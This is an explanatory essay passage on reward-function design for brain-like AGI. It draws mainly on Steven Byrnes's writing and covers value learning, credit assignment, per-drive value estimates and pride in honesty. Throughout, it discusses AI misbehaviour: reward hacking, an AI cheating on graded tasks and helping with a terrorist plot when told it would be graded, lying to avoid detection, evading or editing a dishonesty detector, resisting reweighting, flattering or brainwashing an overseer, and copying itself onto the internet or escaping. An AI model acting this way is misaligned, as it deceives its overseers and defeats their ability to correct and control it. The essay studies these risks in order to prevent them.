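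A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that for every 10,000 ordinary answers, a model starts with 100 that follow a narrow habit suited to one environment and one that comes from reward-seeking, meaning reasoning about what the grader wants. Each round of training makes any successful strategy 1.2 times as common relative to ordinary answers. After 60 rounds in a single environment, the narrow habit accounts for 99% of answers and reward-seeking for 1%. If the same 60 rounds are spread over ten environments, each with its own habit, each habit is reinforced for only six rounds, while reward-seeking is reinforced for all 60 and ends up with about 85% of answers. A brain-like AGI would learn in an extremely varied environment, which on this reasoning should favour reward-seeking. However, the calculation assumes that reward-seeking learned in one environment carries over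 completely to the others.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several aims besides reward would make a model do well in training, and that these are at least as plausible and carry different risks. What a model learns may also stay tied to the context where it was learned, as shard theory would predict. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks they could find. The model readily cheated on graded tasks. When an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, it refused, as the normal version did. But the experimenters could get it to help by telling it that it would be graded and leaving a grader in plain view.

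## How designers could steer what a brain-like AGI comes to value

Designers could influence what a brain-like AGI comes to value by changing what produces reward, which concepts can gain value when reward arrives, or how the system stores that value. They might also write a value in by hand. Nobody has tried any of this on a brain-like AGI, so the evidence comes from animals, people and much simpler programs.

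### Rewarding behaviour and rewarding thoughts

The reward function is a tiny part of a program, but it has an enormous effect on what the program learns to do. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, gets a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes points out that swapping the signs would make it superhumanly good at losing. He complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what to reward and the rest on how to get more reward.

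Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that an AGI wouldn't pick up decent values by watching people. Suppose it sees Ahmed wait in a queue and get ice cream. It learns that the queue leads to ice cream, so queuing gains value if the AGI already values ice cream. But nothing in the scene makes it want to do what Ahmed does. Most people feel some pull to fit in with others, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives. An AGI would have that pull only if somebody programmed it in, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

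Even a simple rule against lying is hard to write. A program can subtract reward when people catch the AGI in a lie, but not when nobody notices. Suppose a lie gains the AGI 1 unit of reward and getting caught costs 10. If people catch a share p of its lies, the average value of lying is

1 − 10p

If an AGI gets a reward of 1 for each lie and a penalty of 10 when people catch it, and they catch half its lies, it learns that lying is worth −4 on average. If it improves until they catch only 2%, lying is worth +0.8. Raising the penalty to 100 would lower the break-even detection rate from 10% to 1%, but the AGI would still be learning to avoid getting caught. Byrnes therefore expects rewards that depend only on visible behaviour to produce an AGI that schemes. It might, for example, secretly send a copy of itself onto the internet to gather money and power, which would help with almost any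 goal.

People seem to get some rewards from thoughts alone. Someone who realises that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment feels good at once, although nothing around them has changed. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes uses a spider to explain how this could work. Genes can build a detector for a big spider in plain view, but not for one that has crawled under the bed. If the innate penalty came only from the detector, closing one's eyes would bring relief, and people would soon learn that unseen spiders are fine. Byrnes suggests that the brain trains a predictor on visible spiders, and that this predictor also triggers the penalty. The thought of the spider under the bed then keeps its negative value, because it still triggers the innate penalty.

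Designers could try something similar with lying. They would train a detector on cases where they knew the AGI was misleading someone, and subtract 10 whenever the detector recognised that kind of thought. The average value of lying would then be 1 − 10q, where q is the share of dishonest plans the detector recognises. As the AGI got better at fooling people, p would fall, but q might not.

Byrnes thinks rewards that depend on thoughts are necessary, though not sufficient, for aligning any AGI that learns by reinforcement. They seem necessary for an AGI that can outwit every auditor, but frequent audits might be enough to keep p above 10% for a weaker AGI.

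Even a detector of dishonest thoughts could fail. The planner searches for thoughts that score well, so it may find a way of thinking about a lie that the detector misses, much as people call some of their own lies tact. Byrnes has noticed a mild conflict of this kind in himself. He couldn't stop crying when a boss yelled at him, but he can bring on tears by imagining kittens shivering in the rain. An AGI might also edit the detector directly. The detector can learn only from lies that its designers know about.

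One reader of *Reward Function Design* recommends two proposals for reward functions, one meant to let people shut an AI down and the other to remove its incentive to fool its monitors. The reader admits that the evidence comes from toy models. The shutdown proposal also requires the AI to pursue its reward, so designers couldn't combine it with a plan that relies on the AI caring about something else.

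Byrnes would start from the human social drives, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, and leave out their spiteful counterparts. An AGI with sympathy alone might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin, because it would only want people to feel good. He expects Approval Reward to restrain the AGI, partly by giving it some respect for what people want. How to balance the two drives is an open problem. Sympathy would override everything else if it were very strong and have no effect if it were very weak, so Byrnes reasons that some strength in between should work, though he concedes that this argument isn't conclusive.

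In *My AGI safety research* (2025), his biggest worry about this approach is that human social drives may have good effects only in someone who thinks at human speed and lives among people of similar power. Those conditions might have to hold for as long as the AGI runs, and he doubts that designers could provide them.

### Choosing what can gain value

Credit assignment sometimes picks the wrong cause. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett once thought the butterflies in her stomach on a date meant she had found true love, when she was actually coming down with flu.

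Brains avoid some of these mistakes by restricting which cues they can link to which outcomes. In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water that set off a light and a click whenever they licked it. Some rats then received electric shocks, and others became ill. The shocked rats learned to avoid only the light and click, while the sick rats learned to avoid only the flavour.

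Byrnes suggests that the brain's predictor of nausea may receive signals about taste but not about sights and sounds. Timing also matters, because nausea puts an animal off whatever it tasted a few hours earlier, which is about how long toxic food takes to act. Adaikkan and Rosenblum reported in 2015 that neurons in the brain's taste area stay marked for several hours after they fire, so the brain can still link them to the nausea.

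In the medicine-finding AGI, one predictor could forecast the reward for helping patients. If the designers gave it data about patients' health but none about paperwork, the AGI couldn't come to value the statisticians' signature through that predictor. This might make the predictor less accurate, since the signature is a very good sign that reward is coming, but Byrnes points out that greater accuracy in one predictor isn't always good for the whole system.

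The designers could apply such limits only to kinds of data they recognised in advance. If the AGI learned about patients' health mainly from signed trial reports, it would still come to value the signature. A cue can also be of the right kind without being the cause. One of Byrnes's readers has a brother who liked mushrooms until he ate some before a drive on winding roads that made him sick. He has hated mushrooms ever since.

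Another commenter suggests keeping the reward signal out of the AGI's model of the world, because an AGI with no concept of its own reward could hardly come to want it. The commenter admits that this works only until the AGI looks inside its own program. A clever system might also infer the signal from how its preferences changed.

Designers could also control the order in which an AGI learns. Byrnes calls credit assignment "finders keepers", because the first concept that predicts a reward well leaves little surprise to drive learning about later ones. He thinks this is related to blocking, the effect seen with the tone and the light. So designers might first train the AGI in settings where patients recover and no statistician signs anything.

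Suppose the reward is worth 1 and each surprise changes the values of all the concepts present by the same amount. The table shows where the values settle.

| What the AGI experiences | Recovery's value | Signature's value |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery and signature always come together, from the start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Recovery alone always brings reward, then the signature joins it | 1 | 0 |
| The signature alone always brings reward, then recovery joins it | 0 | 1 |
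| Recovery alone brings reward four times in five, then the signature appears in exactly the rewarded cases | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, recovery comes first and reaches a value of 0.8, but eventually loses all of it. Some recoveries bring no reward, and the signature predicts which ones do. Blocking therefore protects the intended concept only if that concept predicts reward at least as well as its rival. If the reward depends on a successful trial, the signature will nearly always be the better predictor. The designers would therefore have to reward recovery itself, and would need a reliable way to measure it.

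### Keeping track of where value comes from

An ordinary critic stores one number for each situation, which doesn't show whether a plan appeals to the AGI because it helps patients or because it wins applause. Byrnes suggests a separate value estimate for each innate drive. If the total reward is a weighted sum of the drives' rewards, the total value is a weighted sum of the estimates:

V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + w₃V₃ + …

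The temporal-difference rule updates each estimate using the reward from that estimate's drive. Suppose the medicine-finding AGI has three drives and is choosing between publishing a striking result and repeating the trial first.

| Plan | Curiosity | Helping patients | Approval | Total with equal weights | Total with approval halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.85 |
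| Repeat the trial | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

The designers can see that publishing is ahead only because of approval. They could see this even if they didn't understand the plan, and even if many steps lay between the plan and the drive that made it attractive. They can also halve the weight on approval, and without any further learning the AGI will prefer to repeat the trial. An AGI with a single stored number would have to relearn its values from experience.

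Animals seem able to do something like this reweighting. For example, rats approached a lever they had turned away from once they lacked salt. Byrnes compares reweighting to a car's steering wheel, which has to work instantly. But a driver can see the road, and Byrnes admits it is much harder to tell where an AGI is heading.

Reweighting can't make an AGI care about something that none of its drives measures. Each estimate also depends on the AGI continuing to behave as it did when it learned the estimate. If the AGI chose the later steps of a plan to win approval, reducing the weight on approval will change those steps, and the estimates for all the drives will be out of date until the AGI learns more. An AGI that foresaw the reweighting might also try to prevent it.

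Designers can use the separate estimates to monitor an AGI, but only for the things they thought to have it estimate. A plan to inform people and a plan to flatter them could both show 0.7 for approval. Byrnes calls this "ersatz interpretability", a poor imitation of understanding the system. He says that deciding whether to trust a powerful AGI's low forecast of harm is essentially the alignment problem again, since the forecast may be wrong in the new situations that matter.

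He has also sketched a record of how each concept gained its value. For his phone habit, it would link Twitter to an innate drive, and reaching into his pocket to Twitter. The record would have no effect on the system's choices, and he isn't sure it could work. It would help designers look for proxy goals by showing that the signature had gained its value from the reward for successful trials. But the record wouldn't show whether the AGI still valued the signature only as a sign of reward. A record for Allport's sailor would link the sea to his wages, although he still longs for the sea without them. Designers would still need something like the withdrawal test.

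### Choosing a goal and pursuing it

What people value may also depend on whether they are choosing a goal or already pursuing one. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues, 2014) proposes that people weigh costs and benefits carefully while choosing a goal, but once they have committed to it, progress towards it dominates what feels valuable. That would explain why people deliberate over which film to watch and then sit through a bad one.

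According to O'Reilly and colleagues, each sign of progress releases some dopamine, which reinforces the actions and subgoals that led to it. The cues that gain value would then depend on the person's current goal. For example, a card that fits onto a stack means nothing until someone starts a game of solitaire, but then finding one can keep them playing for hours. The evidence is mostly everyday experience, plus a computational model showing that the scheme can work.

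Designers could copy the division, though the paper is about brains and doesn't propose a safety measure. They might have people review each goal while the AGI is still weighing it up, and make the AGI return to that stage every few hours. It would then have less time to become attached to any one means.

Signs of progress are themselves cues, so an AGI could become as absorbed in them as a solitaire player. It would also be least responsive to evidence of harm while pursuing its goal, which is when most of that evidence would appear. People have a partial safeguard, since a persistent lack of progress makes them reconsider, but a harmful plan that was going well wouldn't trigger it. O'Reilly and colleagues think people also keep a more balanced estimate in the background, which affects their next choice, but that might be too late for an AGI whose first mistake could be irreversible.

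### Writing a value in by hand

Herd proposes reading and adjusting the critic directly. He thinks that what people call their values may largely be the critic's estimates, extended from food and water to abstractions such as freedom. If a brain-like AGI worked this way, its designers could prompt it to think about a concept and read the critic's estimate for that concept. They could then raise the estimate by strengthening the connections from the active concept to the critic.

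Most of the good evidence about the brain's critic comes from animals learning about rewards a few seconds away. Herd acknowledges that there are no direct data on how the critic handles complex or abstract ideas. One commenter objects that a person's critic would rate heroin very highly if they took it, yet most people don't want to take it. The commenter thinks this reluctance is stored in the actor, so anyone who looked only at the critic would miss it. Herd replies that the critic trained the actor and also judges the consequences a person imagines, such as addiction. That may be true of people, but the CoinRun agent's behaviour didn't match its critic, so designers would have to check that an edit to the critic had also changed the AGI's behaviour.

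Another commenter worries that a critic that valued freedom could reward itself just for imagining it. Herd answers that real rewards would correct this. For example, someone who daydreams about a meal all afternoon will be hungry in the evening, and will learn that daydreaming doesn't feed them.

In 2023, Byrnes described a similar plan, which he called mediocre. He compares it to hearing one's hero declare that the moon is awesome. The moon gains value for the fan, and so do moon-themed trading cards and the idea of going there, because the value of a thought depends on the values of its parts. To give an AGI a value in a similar way, designers would let it watch videos, note which of its neurons became active when someone spoke of "human flourishing", and set the value of that concept very high. As *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* explains, they would then stop its desires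 from updating or, more realistically, make sure that this desire never faded and that no other became as strong.

The neurons might represent a person saying the words, so the designers would have to study them further before changing anything. Some evidence suggests that researchers can find and strengthen a concept in a model. In 2024, Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, which then brought up the bridge in almost every answer and described itself as the bridge. But this made the model think about the bridge constantly, which is different from making it value the bridge.

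Byrnes chose flourishing over helpfulness partly because the concept of flourishing is easier to locate in the AGI. An AGI can learn about flourishing by watching other people. To find the neurons for "I am being sincerely helpful", designers would have to identify a moment when the AGI was sincere, which is hard because its behaviour would look the same if it were pretending.

The plan avoids cue-value transfer at first but soon depends on it again. An AGI that valued only flourishing would have to reason its way to every routine act, such as recharging its battery. Byrnes expects that useful steps would need some value of their own. Suppose flourishing is worth 1, and each step back from it is worth 0.9 times as much as the one it leads to. Means that are one, two and three steps away are then worth 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. If the AGI averages the values of a plan's parts, no plan made up only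 of means can be worth more than flourishing. If it adds them, a plan containing all three means is worth 2.44, and the AGI would prefer that plan to flourishing. Byrnes hopes that the AGI would still value flourishing well above the means, but concedes that it might pursue them at the expense of flourishing.

He doesn't expect the AGI to cheat by redefining flourishing, because it would judge that plan by the values it already had. Similarly, if a supervillain threatened the moon, someone who loved it wouldn't tape up a paper circle and call that the moon. One commenter replies that people do this kind of thing all the time. Someone who values harmony may do no more than avoid arguments, and their shallow idea of harmony will lead them to reject the suggestion that this isn't real harmony. An AGI with a shallow concept of flourishing might defend it in the same way, and freezing its values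 would make the mistake permanent.

By 2025, Byrnes had become more pessimistic about inserted values, mainly because the AGI would keep learning, which would change the concepts those values are attached to. Some researchers hope to find a concept so precise that it keeps its meaning whatever the AGI learns. Byrnes knows of none that would stay precise in every future the AGI could bring about, be safe for a powerful AGI to pursue single-mindedly, and help protect the world from other AGIs. He is also uneasy about building a motivation system unlike that of any agent that has ever existed.

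### Two routes to pride in honesty

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he returns to designing rewards and proposes letting the AGI learn the value it needs. He wants an AGI that works out what to do about the dangers of superintelligence and tells people what it finds, even when they don't want to hear it. Such an AGI would have to take pride in being honest, and he sees two ways people come to take pride in something.

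His example is Bob, a proud wine connoisseur. Bob may have taken up wine because his friends and heroes admire people who know about it. Or he may just love the taste. In that case he gets excited when other people talk about wine, comes to admire them, and then takes pride in being a connoisseur because they would approve of it.

Designers could use the approval route by programming the AGI to care about the opinion of a particular person, whom Byrnes calls Hugh. This would give them more control than parents have over whose opinion a teenager cares about. But they would have little control over how the AGI won Hugh's approval. For example, if Hugh approves of answers that please him, the AGI could win his approval by giving him pleasing answers.

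| Kind of answer | Number | Does Hugh approve? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and pleasing | 60 | Yes |
| Dishonest and pleasing | 40 | Yes |
| Honest and unwelcome | 20 | No |

Most of the answers Hugh approves of are honest, but pleasing him predicts his approval perfectly. In the simple learner used for the signature, pleasing Hugh would end up with a value of 1 and honesty with a value of 0. Such an AGI would flatter and deceive him when that worked better than honesty. If it cared about his approval in the distant future, it might be even more dangerous, because the surest way to get that approval could be to take over and brainwash him.

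The other route starts from an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. These drives alone don't make an AGI honest, since a clear view of the world helps with nearly any goal, including dishonest ones. But an AGI that loved understanding might come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and then take pride in doing so itself. Byrnes thinks this is how he became scrupulous about honesty and keen to share what he has figured out.

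Pride is useful here because it rewards what someone is doing now. People can take pride in how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, whom they have no way to manipulate. But wanting to impress a friend tomorrow gives a person a reason to plan and perhaps to deceive. Approval Reward produces both kinds of motive, and the AGI would need it on either route, so some risk of flattery would remain.

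Delight in understanding doesn't reliably make people honest, either. A magician may love working out how tricks deceive an audience and take pride in performing them well. The drive is also close to curiosity, which Byrnes considers dangerous by itself.

He is unsure how love of a subject turns into pride in sharing it. He used to think it came from people wrongly assuming that others share their interests, but a smart AGI would soon correct that mistake. He now suspects that excitement about the subject spills over into thoughts about the other person, which doesn't require a false belief. Yet in his argument with Millidge about empathy, he held that a learner quickly corrects such spillover if no reward follows. For the pride to last, the spillover would probably have to affect the reward itself, as the predictor does with the spider under the bed.

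Byrnes says he would never have thought of such a convoluted plan without the human example. He worries it would break down under new technology or large differences in power, but hopes it is a clumsy version of some simpler principle. Most of the evidence for it is his own introspection, and he admits he may like the idea because the resulting AGI would resemble him. Plenty of people with his temperament disagree with one another, so an honest AGI could still be wrong.

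Byrnes calls this his favourite plan, although he expects it to fail. People might ignore what the AGI told them. If it cared too little about the future, it wouldn't work on the problems that mattered, and if it cared too much, it might escape and deal with them itself. He thinks a balance is possible because some people seem to have found one, but they live among others who can check and restrain them.
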